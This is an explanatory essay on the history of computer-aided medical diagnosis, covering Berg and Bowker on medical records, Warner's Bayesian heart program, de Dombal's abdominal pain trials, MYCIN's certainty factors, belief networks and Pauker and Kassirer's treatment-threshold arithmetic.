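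Berg and Bowker argue that the medical record both describes and helps to shape the body that doctors treat. Nurses take the temperature of a patient, Wood, every eight hours, on the chart's schedule, and that routine helps determine when he sleeps. A peak on the chart may lead doctors to give an antibiotic, which they then judge by later readings on the same chart.

The chart also gives some staff more room to express doubt than others. Doctors write their progress notes in free text, and one entry about Wood's fever reads simply "Origin?" The bacteriologist can report only no growth, a little growth or much growth. Nurses and laboratory workers mostly fill in numbers. A nurse who thinks a reading is odd may well tell a colleague, but the chart has no space to record that doubt.

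Even the doctors' doubts tend to drop out of the record. Each day's notes begin with a short summary of the case, which a doctor rewrites as things change. An evening's discussion of which antibiotics to use becomes a line recording which ones the doctors started. The forms encourage this, since they run from complaint to diagnosis to treatment, as if each had followed logically from the one before. Berg and Bowker point out that phrases such as "now 8 days post-reinfusion" leave out any uncertainty about the diagnosis, the deliberation over treatment, and Wood's fears. Staff have to shorten the story to get on with the work, and Berg and Bowker don't accuse anyone of lying. But a researcher who later takes data from the file will find decisions that look more certain than they were.

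Numbers in the record can also look more precise than they are. Intensive care staff measure a patient's fluids to the millilitre and then add a rough allowance for sweat that is far larger than any error in the measurements.

Having no code can also be a disadvantage. Nurses at the University of Iowa developed a classification of nursing work because they feared that hospital computers would otherwise leave it out. Hospitals often destroyed nurses' notes as soon as a patient left, and an administrator who saw no record of nurses' work might decide that the hospital needed fewer of them. The classification includes codes for giving patients hope and for humour, which the nurses broke down into 15 activities, such as finding out what kind of humour a patient likes.

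### How the problem moved into the doctor's mind

Berg traces how it came to seem natural to treat a doctor's difficulties as something a computer could help with, in *Turning a Practice into a Science* (1995) and his book *Rationalizing Medical Work* (1997). Just after the Second World War, people thought of medicine as scientific because doctors applied scientific knowledge. By the 1960s, many argued that practice itself should be scientific, as Taylor (1998) explains in a review of *Rationalizing Medical Work*. Statistics, which had been a tool for establishing medical knowledge, became a model for how a doctor should think.

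Berg argues that medical writers came to locate the problems of practice in the doctor's mind, which they saw as an information processor with limited capacity. A tool that remembers and calculates is the natural remedy for such a limit. The television pioneer Vladimir Zworykin, who also worked on computer diagnosis, made this case in 1964. Greene and Lea quote him saying that medical information was "far too large to be encompassed by the memory of any single man". He proposed electronic memories as an extension of the doctor's own.

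Tool builders pictured the doctor's reasoning in different ways, and each picture suggested a different tool. Ledley and Lusted saw the doctor as a kind of statistician. Builders of later "expert systems", such as MYCIN, treated the doctor as a logician who applies rules, and protocol writers saw medical work as a series of clear-cut steps.

Berg's history explains why people found the remedy convincing, but it doesn't show that they had misunderstood the problem, since doctors do forget things. Hersh (1998), another review of *Rationalizing Medical Work*, cites studies of doctors overprescribing antibiotics and failing to give heart attack patients proven treatments, and adds that unexplained regional differences in practice gave people another reason to want decision support tools. Berg's account does show how much the emphasis on the mind leaves out. A doctor may miss a diagnosis because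 the clinic is overbooked or a letter has gone astray, and more memory won't solve either problem.

The Cornell Medical Index doesn't fit Berg's account perfectly, since the questionnaire came before the theory that would have justified it. In 1949 Brodman and Erdmann justified it by the doctor's lack of time rather than by any weakness in the doctor's thinking.

### When the findings won't hold still

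Berg also watched doctors at work, and his observations raise a difficulty for the formula. Taylor retells the case of a patient who developed a fever after a bone marrow transplant. Doctors first described the temperature readings as "a single peak", then as stabilising, then as still rising, and then as not responding to treatment. One of four tubes of blood contained bacteria. The oncologist took this as a reason to change the treatment, but the bacteriologist later said that one tube in four meant nothing and that the clinical evidence should decide. The main clinical evidence, an anal fissure, was found only after the first course of treatment had begun.

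Ledley and Lusted's G is supposed to be fixed before the reasoning starts. On this ward, the doctors were deciding what the findings were while also deciding what they meant. A statistician could treat one positive tube in four as a finding and say that the oncologist and the bacteriologist disagree only about its likelihood ratio, which somebody could measure. That seems right for the tubes but works less well for the temperature, because a reading counts as "a single peak" only once the doctors know what came after it.

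Tool builders have to settle such matters in advance, which can take a surprising amount of negotiation. Spinuzzi (2005), in *Reading :: Rationalizing Medical Work*, quotes one of Berg's informants, who complained that people could not agree what to write down as the result of a test: "A figure? The angle the leg makes with the table?" Berg concludes that hard data are data that someone has disciplined people to produce. The data may be very good, but people had to change how they worked to get them.

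He found the same thing in three tools: a statistical program for acute abdominal pain, a program called ACORN for patients with chest pain, and a research protocol for breast cancer. The builders of all three had to make compromises that tied the tool to particular hospitals and narrowed what it could do. Clinical practice changed too, as staff filled in standard forms and concentrated on items they could collect reliably. Taylor gives the example of a patient's home life, which is then left out, though a doctor might well consider it when deciding whether to admit someone. The breast cancer protocol's designers selected the measurements that suited it best, and this even changed who counted as having "potentially curable" disease that had spread, and therefore who could have a bone marrow transplant.

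Berg thinks tools and practices transform each other, with benefits as well as drawbacks, and he does not oppose decision support. Taylor explains this view by comparing diagnostic programs to CT scanners. The useful question about a program is what will happen if a particular hospital adopts it, and asking whether it captures the essence of medical practice makes no more sense than asking this of a scanner. Monteiro's review of *Rationalizing medical work* likewise describes Berg as asking pragmatically who gains and loses what through standardisation. The 85-year-old might lose a doctor's attention to how she manages at home but gain a scan within 24 hours because a protocol required one.

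### Two pictures of the doctor

*Digitizing Diagnosis* (Lea, 2023) agrees with Berg's history on the main point, that developers justified their tools by assuming doctors needed help because their rationality was limited. But it shows that developers could not hold this view consistently, because they also needed doctors to buy and use the tools, and doctors who felt threatened would do neither. So they alternated between describing doctors as learned, rational people reluctant to let computers in and describing them as fallible people very keen to hand over the work.

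Most of Ralph Engle's contemporaries complained that doctors resisted computers, but Engle, who worked on a program for diagnosing blood diseases at Cornell, worried more about doctors who were too keen on them. He feared the machine's "aura of finality and correctness", because a doctor reading a single printed answer could not see the uncertain choices that he and his colleagues had made in building the program. Some of those choices were unavoidable, because when developers looked for raw data in the medical literature, they found that each author reported cases differently.

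According to Greene and Lea, the Cornell team had conceded by 1969 that they could promise at most a program that matched the textbooks, and blood diseases were a relatively easy field. Engle thought doctors could judge a program's answer only if they understood how the program worked, and that they should treat the answer as one input among several. That is a lot to ask of a busy doctor, especially if the program doesn't indicate how likely its answer is to be correct.

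## How a doctor's belief became a number

By 1961, a diagnostic program in Salt Lake City was printing a probability beside each disease it suggested. The physician Homer Warner and his colleagues had followed Ledley and Lusted's suggestion and applied Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease, the heart defects people are born with. In the 1970s, a team at Stanford wanted a similar number for infections but lacked the records to calculate it, so it asked experts how strongly they believed each of their own rules of thumb.

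### Counting patients in Salt Lake City

Warner, Toronto and colleagues chose heart defects for *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961) because a doctor can check the diagnosis by passing a tube into the heart or by operating. The paper's main table has 33 rows, for 32 diseases and a normal heart, and 50 columns, for findings such as the patient's age group, blue skin, or the place on the chest where a murmur is loudest. Each cell holds the percentage of patients with that disease who have that finding, and a further column shows how common each disease was among patients referred to the laboratory.

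The figures came from published reports and the records of 1,035 patients. For defects with too few cases to calculate percentages, the team estimated them from how the defect affects the heart, so the table contained some judgement from the start.

To diagnose a patient, the program multiplied a disease's starting frequency by the percentage for each of the patient's findings. It did this for all 33 rows and scaled the results to add up to 100%. It also counted absent findings. If 70% of patients with a disease had a certain murmur and this patient didn't, the program multiplied by 30%. For one adult, a calculation that ignored absent findings made tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of defects, the most likely diagnosis. Counting them gave an 83% probability of a simple narrowing between the heart and the lungs, and surgeons later confirmed that diagnosis.

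That patient was also breathless when lying down. Without this symptom, the 83% would have been 97%. Because one finding could change the probability so much, Warner and his colleagues wanted only the most objective findings on the list, "even if this must be done at some sacrifice of detail". They suspected that five items did as much harm as good: tiredness, breathlessness when lying down, chest pain, repeated chest infections and fainting. Doctors found these hard to assess, and the published figures for them were poor. All five depend largely on what the patient or a parent tells the doctor.

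Toronto, Veasy and Warner, in *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (1963), then compared the program with three doctors, who made 202 examinations of 74 patients. After each examination, the doctor filled in the computer's checklist and listed possible diagnoses with a probability for each, so the doctors also had to turn their beliefs into numbers. On average, the doctors gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 61%, and the program gave it 62%.

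The program's results depended heavily on who examined the patient. Using an experienced heart specialist's findings, it assigned the correct diagnosis an average probability of 73%, compared with the specialist's own 76%. Using a resident's findings, it assigned 50%, compared with the resident's 48%. The program did help with the resident's reasoning, listing the correct diagnosis in 88% of his cases while he listed it in 76%, but it could not detect a murmur he had missed. Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) concluded in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* that the method was as accurate as an experienced specialist.

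The starting frequencies were less dependable. The table put normal hearts at 10% of referrals, but they made up 32% of the examinations in the 1963 comparison. Toronto and his colleagues warned that these figures applied only to their own laboratory.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Fifty yes-or-no findings can combine in about a thousand trillion ways, and no hospital could count how often each combination occurs in each disease. Warner's team needed only 50 percentages per disease because they assumed that the findings were *independent* within each disease: among patients with the same disease, knowing whether a patient has one finding doesn't help predict whether they have another. The program could then calculate the probability of a combination by multiplying the probabilities of the individual findings.

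Suppose the odds of a disease are 1 to 9, a probability of 10%, and a patient has two findings that each triple the odds. If the findings are independent, the odds become 9 to 9, or 50%. If the second finding merely repeats the first, the odds are only 3 to 9, or 25%, but the program would still print 50%.

Warner and his colleagues knew about this problem. Patients with severe blueness of the skin also tend to have clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, so the team included clubbing in the definition of severe blueness instead of listing it separately. They warned that overlapping findings would raise a disease's probability too far when present and lower it too far when absent. Yet they wrote that, given a correct table and accurate observations, "the calculated probabilities will be correct". That is true only if they caught every overlap, and with 50 findings they probably missed some.

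Critics later called the method "Idiot Bayes", but it can be useful because a program that exaggerates a probability may still rank the diseases correctly. If no other disease in the example has a probability above 20%, the first one ranks top whether its true probability is 25% or 50%. The error may not matter to a doctor choosing what to investigate first, but it matters much more when the doctor is deciding whether the probability is high enough to operate.

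### Stomach pain in Leeds

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal tried the method on a more common problem. In 1971 his team at the General Infirmary in Leeds studied 304 patients admitted with sudden abdominal pain. They entered into the computer what the registrar, a mid-ranking surgeon, had found on first seeing each patient, and kept the result from the treating doctors. In most cases an operation then showed whether the computer and the doctors had been right.

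The program's most probable diagnosis was correct for 91.8% of patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each one. The senior doctors often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer, so the comparison may have favoured them. The program identified 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. Following its diagnoses would have led to six unnecessary operations, while the surgeons performed more than twenty.

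About half the patients had "non-specific abdominal pain", which mostly meant that nobody found a cause. The program included this as a category, so it could indicate that none of its named diseases fitted. Eight patients needed urgent surgery for conditions that were not on the program's list, and the team counted all eight as failures. In two other cases the doctors could not agree on what they had found, so there was nothing to enter. The team described this as the system failing safe, but still counted both cases as failures.

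When the team extended the trial to 552 patients, the program's accuracy stayed about the same, but the doctors improved markedly. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%. After the trial ended in August 1972, the figures moved back towards their old levels. Taking part in the trial had evidently helped the doctors, but the program's calculations may not have been the reason.

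Adams, Chan and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes in a much larger study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986). It covered 16,737 patients at eight centres and compared a period before the system arrived with one after. The first doctor's diagnosis was correct in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after, and the rate of burst appendices halved. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

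At four of the centres, the researchers gave different doctors different parts of the package. Doctors who only filled in a structured paper form raised their accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, while those who also used the computer reached 64.8%. So more than half of the gain came with the form, which listed what junior doctors should ask and look for. Part of the overall improvement also came from a scoring rule. Doctors who made no initial diagnosis were counted as wrong, and their share fell from 14% to 2%. Leaving the diagnosis open may have been reasonable in some of those cases at that stage.

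The computer was correct in 68% of the cases doctors ran through it, a lower rate than in Leeds. Adams and colleagues point out that junior doctors had supplied the findings this time, which fits what happened with the resident in Salt Lake City. *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports that in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, a program for abdominal pain was correct 48 to 59% of the time, while doctors were correct 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that such systems had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

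Both results can be right, because Sutton measured whether the program beat the doctors, while the larger study measured whether doctors did better with the forms, the computer and the feedback than without them. A program less accurate than its users could still remind them to check for something. But the 91.8% from Leeds is weak evidence of how well the same arithmetic will work in another hospital.

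### The expert who accepted 0.7 but not 0.3

Warner and de Dombal could count patients. At Stanford in the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan were building MYCIN, a program to advise doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and later meningitis. They instead got its knowledge by asking specialists for rules of the form "if these things are true, then conclude this". *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the team's own later account, reports that the specialists hedged, saying that an observation "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it.

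The team first planned to attach a probability to each rule. One rule covered a round bacterium that takes up a particular stain and grows in chains. The expert rated the evidence that it was a streptococcus at 0.7. If that is a probability, there is a 0.3 probability that it is not a streptococcus. The expert would not accept this, because all three observations pointed towards streptococcus. In their 1975 paper, Shortliffe and Buchanan concluded that the number measured how far the evidence supported the identification and was not a probability.

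The expert had a good point, but it didn't require giving up probability. Suppose one in ten such bacteria is a streptococcus, and the observations raise the probability to 0.7. The probability of some other organism then falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The 0.3 is the remaining doubt, not evidence against streptococcus. The expert wanted to state how much the evidence had changed the odds, which is what a likelihood ratio measures. Shortliffe and Buchanan built a new measure instead.

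They called it a *certainty factor*. It runs from -1, when the evidence rules the conclusion out, through 0, when the evidence has no bearing on it, to 1, when the evidence proves it. For evidence in favour, the formal definition is:

certainty factor = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

For evidence that supports a conclusion, the factor is the share of the doubt that the evidence removes. If the probability of streptococcus rises from 10% to 73%, the doubt falls from 90% to 27%. The evidence has removed 70% of the doubt, so the factor is 0.7. For evidence against a conclusion, the factor is the share of the probability that the evidence removes, with a minus sign. If the probability falls from 50% to 10%, the factor is -0.8.

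When a conclusion is very unlikely before the evidence is considered, the factor is almost the same as the conclusion's probability afterwards. The team used this to justify leaving out starting probabilities, since many organisms can cause an infection and each is unlikely before there is any evidence. MYCIN handled yes-or-no questions in the same way, but the argument fails for them because one of the two answers must start with a probability of at least 50%.

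In practice the experts chose a number that felt right instead of working out the formula. The philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team on whether they were modelling how doctors think or how they ought to think. The team answered that they were doing neither, and that they wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could understand.

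### Adding up belief

MYCIN needed a way to combine rules that supported the same conclusion. For two positive factors X and Y, the combined factor is:

X + Y(1 − X)

Suppose the doctor is sure about the stain and the shape of the bacterium but only 0.8 certain that it grows in chains. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.7 to get 0.56. A second rule that supports the same conclusion removes a share of the remaining doubt, which here is 0.44. If that rule supports streptococcus at 0.4, the total is 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74. The order of the rules doesn't affect the total.

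Ten rules that each contribute only 0.2 combine to give 0.89, which is reasonable if they are ten separate clues but not if several repeat one another. The team thought this overlap never became a serious problem for infections, though it could be elsewhere.

MYCIN treated a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as not knowing. This cutoff, which was not part of the theory, stopped the program from following up a trace of evidence for one condition of a rule by asking the doctor about the other conditions, when the answers could hardly affect the result. But the cutoff also affected the factors experts wrote. Apart from rules that concluded with certainty, the most common factors in MYCIN were 0.8 and 0.2. The team suspected that experts chose 0.8 because it seemed less binding than 0.9, and 0.2 because it was the smallest number that would get a conclusion past the cutoff. If so, the choice of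 0.2 reflected the program's design as well as the experts' beliefs.

Conflicting evidence caused more trouble. At first, MYCIN added up the evidence for a conclusion, added up the evidence against it, and subtracted one from the other. Eight or nine supporting rules might produce 0.999. A single contrary rule at 0.8 would then bring the total down to 0.199, just below the cutoff, and MYCIN would discard a conclusion that almost everything supported. Around 1977 Bill van Melle changed the rule for factors of opposite sign to:

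(X + Y) / (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs)

The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995. Evenly matched evidence still nearly cancels out, since 0.55 and -0.5 give 0.1.

The revised rule can be interpreted in terms of odds, though this differs from the original definition of the factor. A factor of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 5, which is 1 / (1 − 0.8), and a factor of -0.8 divides them by 5. In the example, 0.999 multiplies the odds by 1,000 and -0.8 divides them by 5. The combined multiplier is 200, which converts back to a factor of 1 − 1/200, or 0.995. The revised rule always gives the same result as this calculation, which is Bayes' theorem with independent evidence, except that it leaves out the starting odds and uses a different scale.

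### Ten cases and a coarser scale

If experts were choosing numbers by feel, it mattered how much the exact numbers affected the advice. In 1979 Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested this on ten meningitis cases by rounding every factor in MYCIN's rules to a coarser scale and running the cases again. With five intervals, for example, the only values left were 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and their negatives.

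| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

The cases with a different treatment appear to be among those with a different list, since the published counts would otherwise add up to more than ten. Even when the only values allowed were 0, 0.5, 1 and their negatives, seven of the ten patients would have received the same treatment. Rounding to that scale was a drastic change, because it turns a typical weak rule of 0.2 into 0, which has no effect, and a typical strong rule of 0.8 into 1, which means certainty.

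The team explained that one antibiotic works against many organisms, so a program can be wrong about the organism and still choose the right drug. MYCIN's chains of reasoning were also short, and often only one rule supported a conclusion, so errors had little room to build up. The numbers did matter for the diagnosis itself, since the lists changed in nine of the ten cases. But ten cases are very few, and rounding is a mild test in one respect, because it raises some numbers and lowers others, while an expert who was too confident about everything would make errors in one direction.

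Still, the test weakens the common complaint that such programs use numbers with more decimal places than anyone's knowledge can justify. The precision was false, but it did no harm for most of these treatments.

### What one number hid

A more serious problem was that a factor could mean several things. Some came from published statistics, such as how often each organism causes meningitis at a given age. Most combined probability with the harm of being wrong. One rule listed the bacterium *Pseudomonas* as a possible cause of infection in a patient with burns, but left out several other organisms that can also infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight to make sure doctors treated for it.

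This is sensible medicine, because a doctor should treat for a deadly infection at a lower probability than for a mild one. But someone who reads the factor can't tell how much of it is probability and how much is fear of missing the infection. If a new drug made *Pseudomonas* easy to treat, the factor ought to fall, even though the infection would be just as common. No one could check the factor by counting infections in burned patients, either. Decision analysts avoid this problem by estimating the probability separately and comparing it with a treatment threshold.

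The factor also included the author's doubt about the rule. A 0.2 could mean that the evidence raises the probability by a modest and well-known amount, or that the author suspected a link but was only 20% sure of it. Only the second is a reason to look for better research. Some authors could have said that they were about 90% certain a link had a strength of 0.5, but MYCIN had no way to record the 90%. The team called such rules "flaky". In the terms of Han and his colleagues, the factor merged probability and ambiguity.

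The wording of questions caused a similar problem. One MYCIN question was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", which relied on the user and the expert meaning the same thing by that word. The team encouraged authors to add explanations but accepted that they could not remove the ambiguity.

### Clouds in summer

In February and March 1976 the team argued about this in electronic messages. Victor Yu, who was writing the meningitis rules, had given many of them factors of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15, below the cutoff, so that small clues could add up. His colleague Carli Scott thought this was close to what clinicians do, since they collect many small signs and then decide whether the total is enough to treat for an organism.

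Clancey objected that nobody can judge how much a clue counts without knowing which other clues come with it. His example was three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds support it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at -0.9. Each rule seems reasonable alone, but on a cloudy summer day with that forecast, they combine to -0.71. Clancey would have put the figure at 0.5, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when he expected neither. Van Melle's later change would have made the result worse, at about -0.88.

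A single rule covering all three facts would solve the problem, but the number of such rules grows quickly with the number of facts. Yu replied that he had separated the clues in his own rules because he believed they were independent, and that doing so covered subtle cases the program would otherwise miss. Clancey came to think the difficulty affected every rule in MYCIN, whatever its certainty factor. Each rule looked like a separate piece of knowledge, but its effect depended on which other rules were present. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, lists this "myth of modularity" among the project's main lessons.

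Jan Aikins raised a different worry. Ken Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, had told her that even if the Stanford experts agreed on the right certainty factors, experts on the East Coast probably would not. A doctor elsewhere might then refuse to use MYCIN. "By defining our CF's at all rigorously, we're inviting disagreement," she wrote. She doubted that the factors should be defined exactly, and thought they should give doctors only a common-sense idea of how valid a rule was.

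Yu thought inviting disagreement was an advantage, because the program's advice affected people's lives. If a doctor on the East Coast had data that contradicted one of their numbers, "we had better know about it". When Aikins suggested the time would be better spent adding medical knowledge, Yu referred her to the passage in Matthew about the houses built on rock and on sand.

Yu has the better argument. Two specialists who both say that a finding "suggests" meningitis may never discover that one means a 20% chance and the other 60%, whereas numbers would expose the difference. But Aikins was right that the team would then have to choose between Stanford's number and Boston's, because the program needs one number per rule. A user who sees only MYCIN's advice won't know about that choice.

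### The return to probability

J. Barclay Adams questioned whether the Stanford team had departed from probability. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (Adams, 1976) showed that a substantial part of their model follows from ordinary probability theory if the pieces of evidence are independent. MYCIN therefore relied on a stronger form of the assumption that had caused problems for Warner's method, since its evidence had to be independent among all patients as well as among those with the same disease.

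That assumption limits the numbers an expert can give. Suppose a disease has a starting probability of 1 in 11, and a finding with a factor of 0.7 raises it to 8 in 11, eight times the original. A second independent finding multiplies the probability again, but by at most 11/8, because a probability can't exceed 1, so its factor must be below 0.04. An expert writing rules one at a time could not know this, and might well give both findings 0.7.

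Adams also showed that MYCIN could rank conclusions in the wrong order. For example, a patient might have either or both of two conditions. Some evidence raises the probability of the first from 80% to 90%, which gives a certainty factor of 0.5, and the probability of the second from 20% to 80%, which gives a factor of 0.75. The second condition has the higher factor but is less likely. The factor measures how much the evidence changed the probability, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know the resulting probability.

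Adams accepted that MYCIN performed well anyway, probably because its chains of reasoning were short and its hypotheses simple, but thought the model would do worse in many other fields. The Stanford team had noticed many of the same faults. In January 1976 Shortliffe set out five alternatives in an internal memo and favoured carefully considering one that included starting probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mainly because the program was already giving good advice. Some of them also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule rather than two or more.

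The team later studied a theory by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer that addresses the streptococcus puzzle. It lets an expert commit 0.7 of their belief to streptococcus and leave the other 0.3 uncommitted, without counting it against streptococcus. The team did not put the theory into MYCIN.

Most of the answers to Adams's criticisms came from *belief networks*, which return to ordinary probability. A belief network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, or more generally from one fact to others that depend directly on it. Each fact has a small table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. According to Wyatt, exact calculation in networks with many connections became possible in 1988 with a method by Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter, who had also been the statistician on the abdominal pain study.

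The two blood tests for giant cell arteritis show how a network avoids double counting. Both respond to inflammation, so the network's arrows run from arteritis to inflammation and from inflammation to each test. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of a clinic's patients have arteritis, and that 90% of those patients and 30% of the others have inflammation. Each test is raised in 90% of people with inflammation and 10% of people without it.

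One raised test result increases the probability of arteritis from 10% to 21%. Multiplying the odds again for a second raised result, as if the two tests were independent, would give 39%. The network gives 24%, because the second test mostly confirms the inflammation that the first already revealed.

A network can handle Clancey's umbrella too, with a table that gives the probability of rain for each combination of season, clouds and forecast. The network uses starting probabilities, ranks conclusions by how likely they are, and allows a patient to have several diseases. It also leaves the harm of missing *Pseudomonas* out of the probability, so doctors can weigh it separately. But it needs more numbers. Three yes-or-no facts need a table with eight probabilities, and ten need 1,024, so the builders still have to decide which connections are weak enough to ignore.

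Networks can also represent an expert's doubt about a number. Wyatt recommends asking experts for a range, because a range shows how much experience the estimate is worth. An expert who is 95% sure that a figure lies between 10% and 30% is about as well informed as someone who has counted 60 patients. If researchers later observe 600 patients, the new data will rightly outweigh the original estimate.

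This gives Stanford and Boston a way to settle their disagreement if somebody collects the data. Until then, each can build an internally consistent network, and the two networks can give different answers for the same patient. The mathematics also doesn't resolve what "adequate" means, because two doctors who use the word differently will enter different facts before the calculation begins.

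## Deciding by calculation, and whether it beats judgement

A 15% probability of arteritis does not settle whether the 85-year-old should have steroids. Her doctor has to make a yes-or-no decision from evidence that comes in degrees. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the *treatment threshold* as the link between evidence and decision. This threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is expected to do more good than harm. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a simple way to calculate it in 1975.

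### The arithmetic of treating

Their method needs two quantities besides the probability of disease, p. The net benefit, B, is how much better off a patient with the disease is with the treatment than without it. The net harm, H, is how much worse off the treatment leaves someone who doesn't have the disease. Treating does more good than harm, on average, when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which is the same as:

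p > H / (H + B)

Suppose treatment harms a patient without the disease by 1 point (H) and benefits a patient with it by 9 points (B), so that the threshold is 10%. If a doctor treats 100 patients who each have a 10% chance of the disease, the 10 who have it gain 9 points each and the 90 who don't lose 1 point each. Gains and losses both come to 90, so it makes no difference whether the doctor treats them. At 15%, treatment gains 135 points and loses 85, so treating is better.

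Now suppose the 85-year-old dreads the side effects of steroids and counts them double. H rises to 2, and B falls to 8 because she would suffer the side effects even if she did have arteritis. Her threshold is now 20%, so with a 15% chance of arteritis she should not have the drug. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) includes this preference in the formula as a multiplier on the harm, so doubling the weight doubles the threshold. A woman who feared blindness most and counted the side effects at half would have a threshold of 5%. The points are invented, but they show why two patients with identical test results may need different treatment.

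A doctor can use the method without knowing whether the patient has arteritis, or even the exact probability that she does. The published figures for a normal CRP put that probability somewhere between 11% and 19%. The whole range favours treatment if her threshold is 10%, and waiting if it is 20%. Decision analysts call this check a *sensitivity analysis*. They repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible figures to see whether the decision changes. The check can also show that doubt about the starting probability matters. The doctor who started from 10% instead of 30% arrived at 4%, and would not treat her even if her threshold was 10%.

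Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi point out in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the 1975 version of the formula assumes the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, and that a well-defined, effective treatment exists. The doctor can raise H if the patient has diabetes, which steroids make worse, but one threshold isn't enough if her headache might come from any of four diseases, each with its own treatment.

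Djulbegovic and his colleagues found a subtler problem when doctors define the disease by the event they want to prevent. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may be deciding whether to stay on anticoagulants. Another clot is both the "disease" and the outcome, so the formula counts it twice. They replace the probability of disease with the risk of another clot, and divide the harm of treatment by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug causes a bleed as bad as a clot in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot is above 2.5%. They note that many guidelines classify a five-year risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low, and that it isn't clear how those figures were calculated.

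### When a test is worth doing

Pauker and Kassirer added the option of testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which produced two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

Suppose a harmless scan detects 80% of arteritis cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of other patients, and a doctor treats when the probability of arteritis is above 10%. If the probability before the scan is 15%, a positive result raises it to 59% and a negative one lowers it to 4%, so the doctor would treat only after a positive result. If it is 40%, a negative result would still leave it at 13%, and the doctor would treat either way. The scan is worth doing when the initial probability is between about 1.4% and 33%. This range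 would be narrower for a test that carried a risk of its own.

Calculating whether a test could change the treatment decision is useful, because doctors can easily order tests that change nothing. *Decision Theory in Medicine* (Albert, 1978) describes a skin test for tuberculosis that is positive in 95% of people with active disease but also in 80% of those without it. If a patient has a 50% chance of active disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 54% and a negative result lowers it to 20%. Both are above a treatment threshold of 10%, so the doctor would treat the patient either way and the test is pointless.

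The 1980 method may also err in the other direction. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, observes that it treats every test result as positive or negative, while many tests give a number. The best cut-off for that number depends on how likely the disease was before the test, and a calculation that ignores this recommends too little testing.

### Feinstein's attack and Lusted's answer

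Before the threshold papers, Schwartz, Gorry and colleagues (1973) complained in *Decision analysis and clinical judgment* that medical schools taught students facts but made little formal effort to teach the logic of using them. They offered decision analysis as a remedy. Alvan Feinstein, a founder of clinical epidemiology, thought the remedy was worse than the problem. In *The haze of Bayes, the aerial palaces of decision analysis*, Feinstein (1977) wrote that clinicians had become "infatuated" with mathematical models. He had already blamed "idolatrous worship" of mathematics for disasters in drug testing. He thought doctors needed to understand the new models, if only "as a weapon for intellectual self-defense".

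Albert, an internist who cited Feinstein's essay, set out the weaknesses of decision analysis more calmly the following year. The probabilities came either from studies of large groups, which a given patient might not resemble, or from experts, who often disagreed. The values were even less reliable. In principle, the analyst finds them by asking which gambles the patient would accept. If a woman would accept up to a 10% risk of blindness, with full health otherwise, to avoid a year of steroids, that year is worth 0.9 on a scale from 0 for blindness to 1 for full health. In practice, many analysts made the values up or asked the same specialists who had supplied the probabilities. Albert also doubted that people can rate death or pain on the same scale as money or lost work.

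Albert reports that Kassirer answered part of this by arguing that people's values are often similar, and that an analysis that falls short of rigour may still be considerably better than informal reasoning. On this view, analysis should be compared with what doctors do now. That is a strong reply, but it leaves open whether patients do better, and Albert found very little evidence that they did. One study from 1974 showed that analysis brought decisions closer to the values people had stated beforehand, but it did not show any effect on health.

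There was also no good way to tell a sound analysis from a poor one. One analysis concluded that if a patient had a sore throat, doctors should take throat cultures from the whole family, even when the patient's own culture was negative. Albert thought this unwarranted, but asked whether the analysis or the intuition was wrong. Another analysis left out a new, less risky scan, and a follow-up paper had to add it.

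Feinstein's most durable criticism probably concerns the accuracy figures for tests. People usually apply Bayes' theorem with one detection rate and one false-alarm rate per test. *The relevance of design issues and new methods*, a commentary on one of his last papers, agrees with most of his analysis and adds that these rates vary with the patients whom researchers select. *The information mismatch, and how to fix it* (2025) explains that fixed rates, which textbooks present as a matter of definition, assume that a test's result depends on nothing about the patient except whether the disease is present. This assumption often fails, for example because a large tumour is easier to see than a small one. Researchers with enough data can fix this by estimating separate rates for different patients, so the criticism is an argument for better calculation as much as for judgement.

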